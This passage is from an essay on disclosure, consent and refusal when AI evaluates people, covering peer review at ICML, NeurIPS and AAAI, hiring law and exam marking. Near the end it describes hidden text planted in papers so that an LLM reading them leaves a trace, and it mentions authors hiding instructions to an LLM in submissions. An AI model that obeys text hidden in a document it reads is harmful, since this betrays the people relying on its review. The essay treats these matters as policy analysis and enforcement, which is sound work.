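In research publishing, submitters bear most of the duty to disclose. *AI Disclosure Without Protection* (Li, 2026) reviewed 15 policy documents from ten organisations, including the publishers Elsevier and Wiley and the conferences NeurIPS and ICLR. Nine of the organisations require authors to disclose their use of AI, and the tenth, the AI ethics conference AIES, forbids text written by LLMs. The policies specify what authors must declare and where.

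Li then looked for rules on what reviewers should do with a declaration of AI use, and found almost none. Only Wiley states that using AI to develop a manuscript is not a reason to reject it, and it says so in its advice to authors, which reviewers may never read. No organisation in the sample tells reviewers how to weigh a declaration or provides an appeal specifically for authors who think theirs counted against them. ICLR does tell reviewers, in its reviewer guide, to alert a senior colleague if they suspect that an author has hidden AI use. Li's sample is small, hand-picked and limited to public documents, so editors may be giving reviewers better advice privately.

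Reviewers' own AI use is treated differently. ICLR permits it if the reviewer declares it on the review form. Elsevier and Taylor & Francis prohibit it, so their reviewers formally have nothing to declare. But more than a fifth of the ICML reviewers who worked under a ban admitted breaking it, and an author cannot find out when this happens. Where reviewers must declare AI use, the declaration normally goes to the journal or conference, while authors' declarations usually appear in the paper for everyone to read. Wellcome's rules for grant applicants, described earlier, are similarly one-sided.

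Readers who rely on a paper want to know how the authors produced it, and nobody relies on a review in the same way, which explains some of this difference. But the earlier argument for notice is based on power over other people's results, which the evaluator has in peer review. If only one side had to disclose AI use, it should arguably be the evaluator.

The imbalance also puts honest authors at risk. Leysen and colleagues tested one form of that risk with 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, where every submission must include a section on AI use. They replaced only that section. The declared use ranged from none, to help with writing, code or research, to an AI agent planning and running the experiments while the authors checked each step, to AI doing all the work. Six AI reviewers wrote 23,652 reviews of the different versions.

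Declaring help with writing, code or research made no significant difference to any reviewer's rating. Declaring that AI had done everything lowered every reviewer's average rating by 0.22 to 4.12 points on a ten-point scale. The agent statement significantly lowered the ratings of three of the six reviewers, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, but by less than half a point each.

Small deductions can still get a paper rejected. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference in which a single AI reviewer accepts the best 27.4% of papers. They then added a declaration that an agent had done the experiments to one accepted paper at a time. In the settings where the rating penalty was significant, the rejection rate for these papers was 8 to 18 percentage points higher than when they were reviewed again without the declaration. In real conferences, several reviewers and an area chair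 share the decision, which would probably dilute the effect. The researchers also used only one wording for each level of AI use and gave the language models little time to reason. They tested no human reviewers, so the results can't show whether people would be harsher.

The experiment compared identical papers, so the AI reviewers were penalising the declaration, not any flaw in the work. Authors who expect this have a reason to understate what the AI did, and many already say nothing. Leysen and colleagues cite an estimate that in early 2025, journals published about 40 papers with statistical signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. They suggest that conferences could require the statement without showing it to an AI reviewer. Wiley comes close to this by having authors declare AI use in the cover letter, which only editors see. Li criticises that arrangement for limiting transparency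 to editors. Hiding the statement during review and publishing it with the accepted paper could satisfy both concerns.

### Notice that people cannot act on

One objection is that notice without an alternative only tells people about something they cannot change. Even with an accurate, prompt and complete notice, Dana may have to do the interview or lose her chance at the job. If the nearby hotels all use the same software, she can't avoid it by applying elsewhere. Notice may even leave candidates worse off, because the employer can use it to argue that they all knew the terms.

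A notice can be useful to people other than the one who receives it, even though the objection is right about most individual candidates. The withdrawn Illinois rules would have required employers to notify unions, and the EU's act requires them to inform workers' representatives, who can bargain over the software when a single worker can't. If notices name the product, rejected candidates can discover that the same system rejected them all, and a lawyer can bring their cases together, as in *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit over screening software that may cover millions of applicants. The students who found 13 notices at 391 employers could use that count as evidence of how poorly the law was working only because it required employers to make notices accessible.

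Notices must be public and specific if journalists and regulators are to learn which employers share a system. They can't collect notices that are emailed to each candidate, and a sentence that an employer "may use AI" doesn't identify the system. An agency with enforcement power must also check that employers post the notices. New York's experience suggests that an agency that waits for complaints will miss most violations. It could instead get customer lists from the companies that sell hiring software and compare them with the posted notices to find employers that haven't posted one.

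The reply is also stronger in hiring than elsewhere. Job applicants are protected by discrimination law, regulators and sometimes unions, so they can report the use of AI to someone able to act on it. An author who learns that a reviewer relied on AI can usually tell only the editor who chose that reviewer.

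## Consent and the right to refuse

Notice alone leaves the evaluator to decide what happens next. An opt-out, unlike a duty to get consent, lets the evaluator go ahead unless the submitter objects. Either is useful only if she can actually refuse. Medical ethics and privacy law have dealt with this problem for decades, and they broadly agree that for consent to be valid, a person must have the relevant information, understand it, have a real alternative, face no penalty for refusing and be able to withdraw later.

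### Four people asked for permission

Suppose four submitters are each asked for consent. A hotel chain wants software to score Dana's recorded interview. A 16-year-old pupil is sitting a compulsory maths exam that an AI system will mark. A small cleaning firm is bidding for a city council contract, and software will score the bids. A doctoral student is one of ten authors of a conference paper that will get an AI review.

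Information is the easiest condition to meet. The cleaning firm is in the best position to learn what it is agreeing to, because bidders can normally ask the buyer questions before the deadline. The doctoral student may know the least, because one author usually submits the paper and ticks the boxes, and the other nine may never see the form.

She probably understands the technology better than the other three, though. The pupil may not understand it at all, and a parent's signature helps only if the parent understands it. Dana most needs to know whether the software would score her higher or lower than a recruiter would. Even as an educated adult, she can't work that out, and the hotel chain may not know either.

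Dana has a real alternative if a recruiter will watch her recording instead. The pupil can't skip the exam, so her only alternative is to have a person at the same board mark her script. The board can offer that as long as it still employs examiners. The cleaning firm could look for other work, but the city may have only one council. The ten authors could send their paper to another conference and lose several months.

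Refusing can carry a penalty even if nobody intends one. Dana may worry that the chain will think she is difficult. The pupil might get her grade later than her classmates, or from a less accurate marker. Public buyers generally have to treat bidders equally, and if an official scores the cleaning firm's bid while software scores the other nine, any loser can complain that the scores aren't comparable. The council would have to use the software for everyone or for no one, so the firm can't opt out alone. The doctoral student's refusal would affect nine other people, one of whom may be her supervisor. She will probably go along with them, and the conference can't tell what she wanted from the submitting author's tick.

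The right to withdraw consent matters most before the AI has judged anything. If Dana withdraws after a rejection, the chain may delete her data, but she still doesn't have the job. If the pupil withdraws after results day, she is in effect asking for an appeal. If the cleaning firm withdraws after scoring, the council must rescore every bid or exclude the firm. The student can withdraw only if her co-authors agree.

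Of the four, only Dana could give valid consent without much trouble for the evaluator. If she refused, the chain could have a recruiter watch her recording without telling the recruiter why it has no score. A board could do something similar for the pupil, but it would cost more and make grades somewhat less comparable.

### Why data protection law distrusts consent

The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and people must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. Under Recital 43, a passage in the preamble that helps courts interpret the law, consent should not be a valid basis for using someone's data where there is a "clear imbalance" between the person and the organisation, particularly where the organisation is a public authority. When refusing is risky, people agree whether or not they are willing, so their agreement is weak evidence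 of willingness.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, applied this to work in its 2020 guidelines on consent. It considers consent a problematic basis for employers to use data about current or future employees, because they are unlikely to feel able to refuse. Dana counts as a future employee. The Board also rejects the argument that people have a free choice because another organisation offers an equivalent service without the condition. On that reasoning, the chain couldn't defend its consent form by pointing out that Dana might apply to another hotel.

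Consent is still possible where people can refuse without penalty. In one of the Board's examples, a film crew wants to shoot in part of an office, and the employer offers equivalent desks elsewhere to staff who don't want to appear. In another, a school asks pupils whether it may print their photographs in a student magazine, and those who refuse lose nothing. An exam board that asks a pupil to accept AI marking is in a harder position, because her grade depends on the marking.

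Because of this distrust, an employer will usually rely on a legal basis other than consent, such as its legitimate interests, and then it doesn't have to ask anyone. Dana could still object on grounds relating to her own situation, but the employer could override her objection if it had compelling reasons. The Board's view also makes it risky for employers to rely on the consent exception in Article 22. The law thus protects Dana from being asked for consent she can't freely refuse, but it doesn't give her a real choice. She benefits only if a regulator, or the employer itself under legal pressure, examines the software properly.

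### A consent rule with little behind a refusal

Illinois, by contrast, requires consent under its 2020 Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act. Before the interview, employers must notify applicants of the AI analysis, explain it, and get their consent. Employers may not use AI to evaluate anyone who has not consented, and they must delete recordings within 30 days of an applicant's request.

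But the act does not require the employer to offer a person who refuses another form of assessment. The employer can stop considering her, so avoiding the AI assessment may mean giving up her chance at the job. The act doesn't define AI, sets no penalties and gives applicants no express right to sue. An amendment in force since 2022 requires employers that rely solely on AI to choose candidates for in-person interviews to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. That may help to expose bias, but it doesn't help an applicant who declined to record a video.

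Such a rule can get nearly every applicant to sign without showing that any of them was willing. Dana's signature would also give the chain a stronger defence than a notice would if she later complained about her score, so she might have been better off with notice alone.

Some people refuse by not applying. In a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* reports that participation was about a quarter lower among those told that AI would do the matching than among those told that people would, or told nothing about it. Employers who lose that many candidates have a commercial reason to offer a human alternative, but they may not notice the loss because they don't see the applications that people never send.

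### California's opt-out

California's privacy regulator has written rules that let some people refuse the use of automated decision-making technology. The state approved them in September 2025 and gave businesses until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules are separate from the civil rights regulations described earlier. They apply to larger for-profit businesses, so they don't cover government agencies or non-profit conferences.

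The rules cover significant decisions, including hiring and admission to an educational programme, when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A person counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it with the other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. If a recruiter does all this, the employer does not have to offer the applicant an opt-out. The right to opt out therefore covers much the same decisions as Article 22.

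Before using the technology, the business must explain its purpose, how it works, which categories of personal information affect its output and how the business uses that output. It must also tell people that they have a right to opt out and how it will make decisions about them if they do. Illinois has no equivalent of this last requirement, which matters because an employer must have an alternative process to describe one. The business may not retaliate against people who use their rights.

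An employer does not have to offer the opt-out if applicants can appeal to a human reviewer who understands the software's output and has the authority to overturn the decision. It does not have to offer either an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the software solely to assess whether a person can do the job, and the software works for that purpose and does not discriminate unlawfully. Similar exceptions exist for admissions and for decisions about allocating work and pay.

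Whether the human appeal is a fair exchange depends on what the applicant wants. In the earlier example, software wrongly rejected 10% of strong candidates and human recruiters 20%, so a strong candidate who opts out has a 20% risk of wrongful rejection. If she accepts the software and appeals a rejection, her risk falls to 2%, assuming the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the software's. A candidate who cares only about getting the job should prefer the appeal, because it gives her two chances to be accepted instead of one.

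These assumptions are optimistic. The reviewer will normally know that the software rejected the candidate, and the Washington hiring experiment suggests that this could strongly influence his decision. The employer may also have filled the job by the time he reviews the appeal. Few candidates may appeal, and if only one in ten rejected candidates does, the overall rate of wrongful rejection falls only from 10% to 9.2%. Someone who expects the software to misread her, for instance because of a stammer, might reasonably prefer to avoid it from the start, and an appeal doesn't help someone who objects to a machine judging her at all.

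Applicants seem to value a human check. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in recruitment, cites two studies in which applicants reacted better to an organisation when a human manager reviewed an AI rejection. For most applicants, the appeal seems a fair substitute for the right to refuse if the employer keeps the position open and the reviewer reads the application before looking at the score. The exception for software that "works" is much harder to defend as an exchange, because the applicant gives up her right to refuse, gets no individual remedy in return, and has to trust the employer's judgement of its own software.

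### Disclosure without choice at AAAI-26

Peer review has no equivalent legal rules, so conferences decide for themselves whether to ask authors for consent. The AI conference AAAI told authors but gave them no choice. In May 2025, before submissions opened, it announced that LLMs would write extra reviews for its 2026 conference and summarise reviewers' discussions (AAAI, 2025). *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 22,977 main-track papers that entered full review received one clearly labelled AI review, with no score or recommendation. The system produced the reviews in less than a day at a cost of under $1 each, which OpenAI covered by donating the use of its models.

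AAAI's *Overview of the AI Review System* names no opt-out for authors. It says they could rebut the AI review as they would a human one, and report serious problems to senior committee members. One of its 23 questions is whether reviewers could opt out of using AI assistance, but the answer does not address this. Several other questions are about confidentiality. The organisers' contracts barred the supplier from storing papers or using them for any other purpose.

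The rebuttal was of limited use because only authors whose papers survived the first phase could reply. The AI review was already available in that phase, when senior committee members decided which papers to reject early. An author whose paper was rejected partly because of a mistaken AI review therefore could not point out the mistake beforehand. The same is true of human reviews, but authors received no additional protection when AI reviews were introduced.

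AAAI could reasonably reply that authors have never been able to veto a reviewer. The organisers replaced no human reviewers, labelled the AI review so that readers could discount it, and left every decision to people, so asking 22,977 sets of authors for permission to add one more opinion may seem excessive. But the AI review did have some influence, and it could contribute to a rejection even though it gave no score. Of the reviewers and committee members who answered a survey, 13.8% agreed that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% disagreed.

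Of the authors and reviewers who answered the survey, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful, 20.2% did not, and 61.5% expected such reviews to be useful in future. Respondents rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in finding technical errors. They also thought that AI reviews overemphasised minor issues and made more technical mistakes.

These figures come from 5,834 voluntary responses, most of them about human reviews. Only 2,009 were about AI reviews, presumably the basis for the 53.9%, and 575 of those came from authors. Even if each of the 575 had a different paper, they would represent only 2.5% of the papers under review. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may not be typical. People with strong feelings in either direction are more likely to answer, so true support could be higher or lower.

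Better data wouldn't settle whether AAAI should have asked authors for permission, because an author can find a review useful and still think the organisers needed it. Many respondents objected on principle in their written comments, arguing that AI undermines the trust and human effort on which peer review depends, and a majority that likes the reviews can't consent on their behalf.

AAAI is continuing the pilot for its 2027 conference. Reviewers now see the AI review only after submitting their own, which should protect their independence. The call for papers still doesn't mention an opt-out. Authors may respond to the AI review, but AAAI again rejects papers with sufficiently negative first-phase reviews without letting their authors reply (AAAI, 2026).

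### Asking first at NeurIPS 2026

The NeurIPS 2026 experiment includes only reviewers who consent and papers whose authors consent. For each paper, it randomly assigns a participating reviewer to work without help, with open-ended access to an LLM, or with LLM access and more structured guidance. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing what help each reviewer had. The LLM runs inside the conference's reviewing site, and the researchers log reviewers' prompts and the model's answers, replacing people's identities with random codes.

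If an author declines, NeurIPS forbids reviewers to use an LLM on the paper. The ban covers every paper for which the conference has not specifically allowed an LLM, and where it has, reviewers may use only the one it supplies. NeurIPS justifies this policy partly by the trust authors place in the conference when they submit unpublished work, and partly by how little is yet known about where LLMs improve reviewing. Reviewers could break the rule privately, as many at ICML admitted doing, so the protection depends on their honesty. The description of the experiment doesn't explain what happens if co-authors disagree.

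Joydeep Biswas, first author of the AAAI-26 report, is also the principal investigator of the NeurIPS experiment, so the difference can't simply reflect different researchers' principles. It may have more to do with whether institutions treat the work as research or as part of running a conference. Universities expect researchers to ask before they experiment on people. At AAAI, university ethics boards examined the design of the survey, while the association's own committees oversaw the AI reviews as part of running the conference. Authors could decline the survey questions but not the AI review. The same may be true at EMNLP, a conference on language technology. The University of Texas at Austin's *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (2026) states that answering the questionnaire is optional and won't affect decisions on papers, but does not mention refusing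 the AI review.

When a study asks for consent, the authors who agree may be more enthusiastic about AI, or may write papers that LLMs handle well, so the results may not apply to authors who refused. Random assignment still allows a fair comparison among the papers that take part. If NeurIPS can get useful results this way, other conferences can't easily argue that asking for consent would ruin research on AI reviewing. ICML also gave authors a choice in 2026, on a much larger scale and outside an experiment.

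### What applicants chose

The best evidence on how people use such a choice comes from call centre recruitment in the Philippines. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company that received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025. The study randomly assigned eligible applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an AI voice agent, or whichever of the two they preferred. The AI identified itself as artificial at the start of the call. It only asked the questions; in every group, a human recruiter made the decision after reviewing the interview and a standardised test.

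Of the applicants who were given a choice and made one, 78% picked the AI. Recruiters made offers to 9.7% of all applicants assigned to the AI and 8.7% of those assigned to a human, so picking the AI may not have been against applicants' interests. Convenience probably explains much of the preference, because applicants could talk to the AI at any time, including right after being invited. Even among survey respondents who expected AI to affect them badly at work, 65% of those with a choice picked the AI, though only 14% of the people invited to take the survey completed it.

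The study does not show whether applicants mind being judged by AI, because a person judged all of them. The way the company offered the choice may also have influenced what they chose. Applicants who did not choose in time got a call from the AI, which explained how it worked and then asked whether they wanted it. The call informed them, but it also made the AI the easiest option. Among people who came to a recruitment site in person, where human recruiters asked them, 69% chose the AI, compared with 82% of those the company dealt with remotely. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the company after the study ended.

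In the group given a choice, applicants asked for a human interviewer in more than 2,800 applications, about a fifth of those where the applicant chose. In the group assigned to the AI, 5% of interviews ended because the applicant was unwilling to talk to it. The minority that wants a person is too large for an employer to ignore, and this company managed to accommodate it.

Choice can also carry a hidden penalty. Applicants who chose the AI interviewer had slightly lower test scores than those who chose a human, averaging 47.5 against 49.8 out of 100 on the analytical part. An employer that noticed this could count the choice itself against them. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi in which applicants as a whole gain from having the choice if firms ignore it. If firms use it as evidence, stronger applicants benefit and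 weaker ones end up worse off than if their interviewers had been assigned at random, even when applicants know that firms are watching what they choose.

An evaluator that promises not to penalise a refusal must also avoid drawing conclusions from an acceptance. During the experiment, recruiters could not tell whether a remote applicant had chosen the AI or been randomly assigned to it. In ordinary use, when every applicant chooses, recruiters could tell from the recording what each one chose. The employer could restore the uncertainty by assigning some applicants at random, but those applicants would lose their choice. Alternatively, recruiters could work from transcripts that don't identify the interviewer.

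### Whether imperfect consent is worth having

Even a well-designed choice may mean little to the person making it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, writing about medical consent in the early 2000s, pointed out that people consent to something under a particular description. A job applicant may agree that "AI will help to assess my interview" without agreeing that a model will mark her down for pausing. A longer form doesn't solve this, since it gives her more to read and still can't list everything. O'Neill thought consent procedures were useful mainly as assurance that nobody had deceived or coerced the person. She and Neil Manson later argued that consent waives obligations people already owe one another, so those obligations have to come first. An employer that uses a worthless test wrongs its applicants even if they all sign a consent form.

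The American privacy scholar Daniel Solove argued in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) that people rarely read or understand privacy notices, and that even a careful reader couldn't keep up with the number of organisations asking for consent. A jobseeker who sends out a hundred applications would have to study a hundred systems. In *Murky Consent* (2024), he went further, arguing that most privacy consent is a fiction and that the law should let it justify very little. Under his proposal, organisations would have duties, such as avoiding unreasonable risks, whatever people had agreed to.

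Both criticisms are strong against using a signature to excuse the evaluator, but weaker against a right to refuse, which can do some good even if most people use it thoughtlessly. If a fifth of applicants can ask for a human interviewer, the company has to keep enough recruiters who know how to interview. Those recruiters can take over when the AI fails, and the company can compare the AI's results with theirs. People who never read the form benefit too. A pupil who accepts AI marking is safer if her exam board still has experienced examiners because other pupils refused.

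This reply has limits, since an employer in Illinois can satisfy the consent rule without having any human route. The useful part of a right to refuse is the requirement to provide an equally good alternative, and the evaluator should have to show that people who choose it do about as well as comparable people who don't. Without that evidence, a human route could become so slow that people avoid it, and the evaluator could then cite low demand as a reason to close it.

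Individual refusal works reasonably well for Dana and for authors, but not for the council and the exam board, which need to judge everyone in the same way. Before adopting the system, such evaluators could consult people collectively through trade associations, teachers or pupils' representatives, and let a regulator test it. Afterwards they could offer a human check to anyone who asked. Because these measures are not consent, evaluators shouldn't describe them that way.

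## A test of consent: the ICML 2026 conference

The fullest real test of a right to refuse AI review took place at ICML in 2026. For 23,918 papers in its main research track, the conference asked authors whether reviewers could use LLMs on their work, and chose reviewers to match. It then rejected papers submitted by reviewers who had broken the rules, and ran a randomised trial to see whether the policy affected the results.

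### Two policies and the price of refusing

*Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) reports that after ICML completely banned LLMs in reviewing in 2025, some senior researchers told the organisers that such bans were unrealistic, while others warned that reviewers who delegated their work to an LLM were undermining authors' trust.

In November 2025 the organisers surveyed 1,100 people who had reviewed for the previous conference. Of the 150 who replied, several asked why neither proposed policy was a complete ban. The organisers then asked another 500 people to choose between a complete ban and limited use, and 74 replied. As reviewers, about 40% strongly preferred the ban and about 30% strongly preferred limited use. As authors, about half said they would require the ban for their own papers. Any single rule would have alienated a large group,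 so the organisers adopted both.

Under the ban, reviewers could not use an LLM at any stage, apart from unintended use inside tools such as search engines and spell checkers. Under the permissive policy, they could use a privacy-protecting LLM to understand the paper, find related work and polish a finished review, but not ask it for a summary, a critique or a draft. In ICML's example workflow, the reviewer forms and writes down every judgement outside the LLM.

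Authors could either require the ban or allow both policies. Papers whose authors required the ban went only to reviewers working under it, while other papers could get reviewers under either policy. ICML hid each paper's choice from reviewers and area chairs so that nobody assessing the paper could hold a refusal against its authors. Reviewers under the permissive policy could still work out that the authors had allowed it, but reviewers under the ban couldn't tell, because they handled both kinds of paper.

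However, if a paper required the ban, any of its authors who also reviewed for ICML had to be willing to review without an LLM. Every paper had to nominate one of its authors as a reviewer, so nearly every team that required the ban had someone under this obligation. The survey respondents overwhelmingly thought the condition was fair, which makes sense, since an author who doesn't want an LLM used on her paper has little reason to use one on someone else's.

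But refusing was harder for some authors than for others. About 40% of respondents said that losing LLM help with writing would hamper them, and that they might stop reviewing. Refusing adds very little work for a researcher who writes English easily, but it may add many hours for one who relies on an LLM to turn rough notes into readable English. The condition therefore probably discouraged refusal most among authors who find English hardest.

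### Fewer refusals than expected

Authors required the ban for 7,041 papers (29.4%), fewer than the half the survey had suggested. The other 16,877 papers were open to either policy.

Chance is an unlikely explanation, because a result of 50% from 74 replies could easily be off by eleven points but is unlikely to be off by twenty. The respondents may not have been typical, though, since about 85% of the people invited did not reply, and those who objected strongly to LLMs had the most reason to answer. Reviewers' later choices also suggest this. Of the 16,824 reviewers whom ICML asked for a preference, only 16.2% chose the ban, 33.9% chose the permissive policy and the rest accepted either.

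Survey respondents also answered alone, whereas most papers have several authors. If one author wanted to keep using an LLM for reviewing, the others had to either persuade that author to stop or give up the ban. Suppose half of all authors would accept the condition, and each paper has two authors who review. If they decide independently and both must agree, only a quarter of papers would require the ban. The organisers had reminded respondents of the condition, but respondents could accept it in a questionnaire without having to follow it.

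These explanations are guesses. A survey after the review process went to reviewers and chairs, and its published results do not cover why authors chose as they did. The 29.4% is therefore the share of teams that refused under ICML's terms. More would probably have refused if doing so had no drawbacks for them.

The refusal also covered less than authors might have assumed. It bound reviewers, but Kim and colleagues report that area chairs, who weigh the reviews and recommend a decision, received no specific guidance on LLMs. Of the 160 area chairs who answered the survey, 75 had used an LLM. Of the 72 who described their use, 46% had combined the views of different reviewers, 17% had used it to understand papers and 8% to identify strengths and weaknesses. ICML's system hid refusals from area chairs, which protected authors from retaliation but also meant that the people with the most influence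 over decisions could not respect authors' wishes. Mao, who handled 16 papers as an area chair, found this confusing (*ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, 2026).

### Catching reviewers who broke the ban

To enforce the ban, the organisers hid markers in the copies of papers that reviewers received. If a reviewer gave one to an LLM, the marker usually left a recognisable trace in the LLM's text. The organisers did not use general AI-text detectors, and a person checked every flagged review. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues reported that this method flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers. They estimated a one in 10,000 chance of even one false flag among the roughly 53,000 reviews written under the ban.

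ICML deleted the flagged reviews, leaving some area chairs to find replacements. It also deleted all the reviews by 51 people who had used an LLM in more than half of theirs, and removed those people from the reviewer pool. It rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because their author teams had nominated reviewers who were flagged, 398 in all. The other 108 flagged reviewers committed the same breach but lost no papers, because they had not been nominated for any paper still under review.

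Some of these breaches may not have wronged any author, because reviewers under the ban also handled papers whose authors had allowed LLMs. ICML's figures don't separate those papers from the ones whose authors had refused. ICML penalized reviewers for breaking their promise to the conference, regardless of what the paper's authors had wanted.

NeurIPS used a similar method in 2026 and met more open criticism. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, who thinks that a trap that presumes bad faith damages the relationship reviewing depends on. Nihar Shah, who led ICML's effort, told the same outlet that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of reviews pasted from AI.

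Auer's experience also suggests a risk to authors. He noticed the hidden text in a paper, assumed its authors were trying to manipulate an LLM, and at first rejected it. He changed his mind after finding hidden text in a second paper. NeurIPS told reviewers who asked about the text not to penalise the papers, but a reviewer who never asked could have rejected an innocent author's work. An evaluator that uses hidden markers could reduce this risk by having a chair confirm every rejection for suspected manipulation.

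### Co-authors punished for someone else's review

The 497 rejected papers had co-authors, many of whom had presumably broken no rule. ICML's rules allow it to reject every paper by a reviewer who breaks the LLM policy, whatever the papers' merits.

The best defence of this penalty is that the whole team owes reviewing work. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues), the programme chairs describe reviewing as giving back for the service that authors receive, and the nominated reviewer does this on the paper's behalf. Milder penalties might not deter anyone. Removing someone from the reviewer pool, for example, relieves them of unpaid work, which an overloaded reviewer might welcome. The flagged reviewers also had a choice, as ICML assigned the ban only to people who had chosen it or said they would accept either policy.

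Co-authors could not have prevented the breach, so a doctoral student whose only paper ICML rejected because of it had done nothing wrong. The same chairs warn group leaders that they may lose all their papers if one contains abuse, such as hidden instructions to an LLM, whether or not they knew about it. That rule is harsh but arguably reasonable, because every author can read a paper before it is submitted. Co-authors cannot read a colleague's reviews, since the papers under review are confidential. ICML also showed each reviewer's assigned policy only to that reviewer, so co-authors could not look up which rules a colleague had to follow.

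In 2025, after rejecting papers because of irresponsible reviewing, EMNLP considered removing the reviewer's name from the paper. According to *New Desk Rejection Practice for EMNLP 2025*, the organisers regretted that rejections affected co-authors who had met their own obligations, but decided that dropping a name would violate the rules on authorship. Some respondents to ICML's survey suggested barring offenders from submitting for several years. That penalty seems fairer, because future co-authors would know about it before working with the person.

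Neither the chairs' announcement nor ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* describes an appeal, though the ethics rules allow ICML to share offenders' names with other conferences and journals that ask for them. The chairs would presumably respond that false flags were extremely unlikely, and they are probably right about whether an LLM was used in a review. But a low error rate would not resolve a reviewer's claim that he had misunderstood his assignment, or the objection of a co-author who accepted all the facts and disputed only the penalty. In the survey two months later, 9.7% of reviewers were unsure which policy they had worked under, although ICML had displayed it on every paper.

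### The randomised trial

Kim and colleagues, who include all four of ICML's programme chairs, also tested whether the policy affected results. Of the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed either policy, they randomly moved 1,686 to the ban and left the other 15,191 under the permissive policy. ICML had announced in advance that it might randomise some assignments. No author who had refused LLMs received a reviewer allowed to use them, so the experiment could only add to the protection authors had asked for.

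ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers that moved to the ban and 26.5% of the others. Their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale, and reviewers were about equally confident. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them very slightly higher. Length may explain part of that difference, which fell by half when the researchers adjusted for it. An earlier experiment at NeurIPS found that padding a review with useless text raised its ratings.

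In a smaller comparison, the researchers randomly assigned 1,920 reviewers to one policy or the other, then looked at 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group. The two groups' scores for the same paper differed by an average of 0.002 points, and area chairs saw no difference in the quality of their reviews. Reviewers were eligible only if they were willing to follow either policy and all their papers allowed LLMs, so the participants may not represent all reviewers.

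The trial compares the policies precisely. Given the number of papers, the true gap in acceptance rates is probably no more than two or three percentage points in either direction. The trial is a much weaker test of whether human reviewers and LLMs would reach the same decisions, because many papers under the permissive policy had reviewers who were working under the ban, and reviewers under both policies broke the rules.

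### How many reviewers kept to the rules

After the review process ended, 1,311 reviewers answered an anonymous survey. Of those under the ban, 22.5% admitted using an LLM, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one forbidden use. In the permissive group, 24.2% had used an LLM to brainstorm feedback or questions, 16.2% to draft an outline or part of the review, and 14.8% to identify a paper's strengths or weaknesses. In the same group, 40.7% had used one to check technical correctness, which the policy did not mention. Reviewers therefore sometimes used LLMs for considerably more than the understanding and polishing that authors had agreed to.

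The researchers also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a commercial program that classifies text as human-written, AI-generated or mixed. It classed 52.2% of reviews of no-LLM papers as human-written, compared with 37.0% for papers under the permissive policy. For papers whose authors had required the ban, the share was 50.6%.

| Measure | Ban | Permissive policy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
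| Hidden markers | Flagged 1.5% of reviews | Flagged 2.9% of reviews, with no penalty | Catch mostly careless copying |
| Anonymous survey | 22.5% of reviewers admitted using an LLM | 36.5% of reviewers admitted a forbidden use | Volunteers reporting on themselves |
| Pangram | Did not class 47.8% of reviews as human-written | Did not class 63.0% of reviews as human-written | Cannot tell how much of the judgement was the reviewer's |

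The survey probably understates the breaches. ICML excluded the reviewers it had caught, and the top quarter of reviewers, who may be more conscientious, made up 41% of respondents. Adjusting for their overrepresentation barely changed the results, but reviewers who rushed their work were also unlikely to complete a voluntary nine-minute questionnaire.

Pangram might err in the other direction. A reviewer who wrote every word and then let an LLM improve the English could end up in its "mixed" category. That still broke the ban, but it was a much smaller breach than pasting in a model's opinion. The permitted spelling and grammar tools might also affect the classification. The survey counts people who broke the rules at least once, while Pangram counts reviews, so their figures can't be compared directly. The share of no-LLM reviews that involved an LLM is uncertain, but all the evidence indicates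 that it was well above the 1.5% that the markers caught.

### What refusing was worth

If ICML accepted the same share of papers whether or not authors refused LLM review, then judging by acceptance rates alone, an author who insisted on the ban and gave up LLMs for her own reviewing seems to have gained nothing. Someone who values a procedure only for its results could reasonably advise her not to bother.

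The trial doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Pangram classed 58.8% of the reviews of papers that moved to the ban as human-written, compared with 37.0% for papers left under the permissive policy. If that is roughly right, the ban changed only about a fifth of the reviews. If replacing every AI-assisted review of a paper with a human-written one raised its chance of acceptance by ten percentage points, the trial would show a gap of about two points, which its results can't rule out. Equal averages could also hide changes in which papers got in. Conferences accept a similar share of papers every year, so even a serious change in the quality of judging might leave the overall rate almost unchanged.

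Some authors' reasons for refusing don't depend on the result. An author may not want to send her unpublished work to an AI company, or may want a colleague to read it. Several reviewers who avoided LLMs gave similar reasons. One hoped other people would read his papers personally, so he thought it only fair to do the same for theirs. Authors who refused for such reasons have the most cause to complain about the breaches. The ban gave them more human-written reviews, but nearly half of the reviews they received apparently involved some AI, which they had asked ICML to prevent.

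The near-identical results also support offering the choice. ICML found no sign that one author's refusal made another's acceptance more or less likely, whereas an exam board might deny a pupil a human marker because her refusal could affect other pupils' grades. ICML had also promised to compensate if scores under the two policies differed systematically. A conference that can let authors refuse without measurably affecting anyone else's chances needs a good reason not to. The strongest would be the extra work for reviewers, since 76.3% of those who used an LLM said it saved them time, though people often overestimate how much AI helps them.

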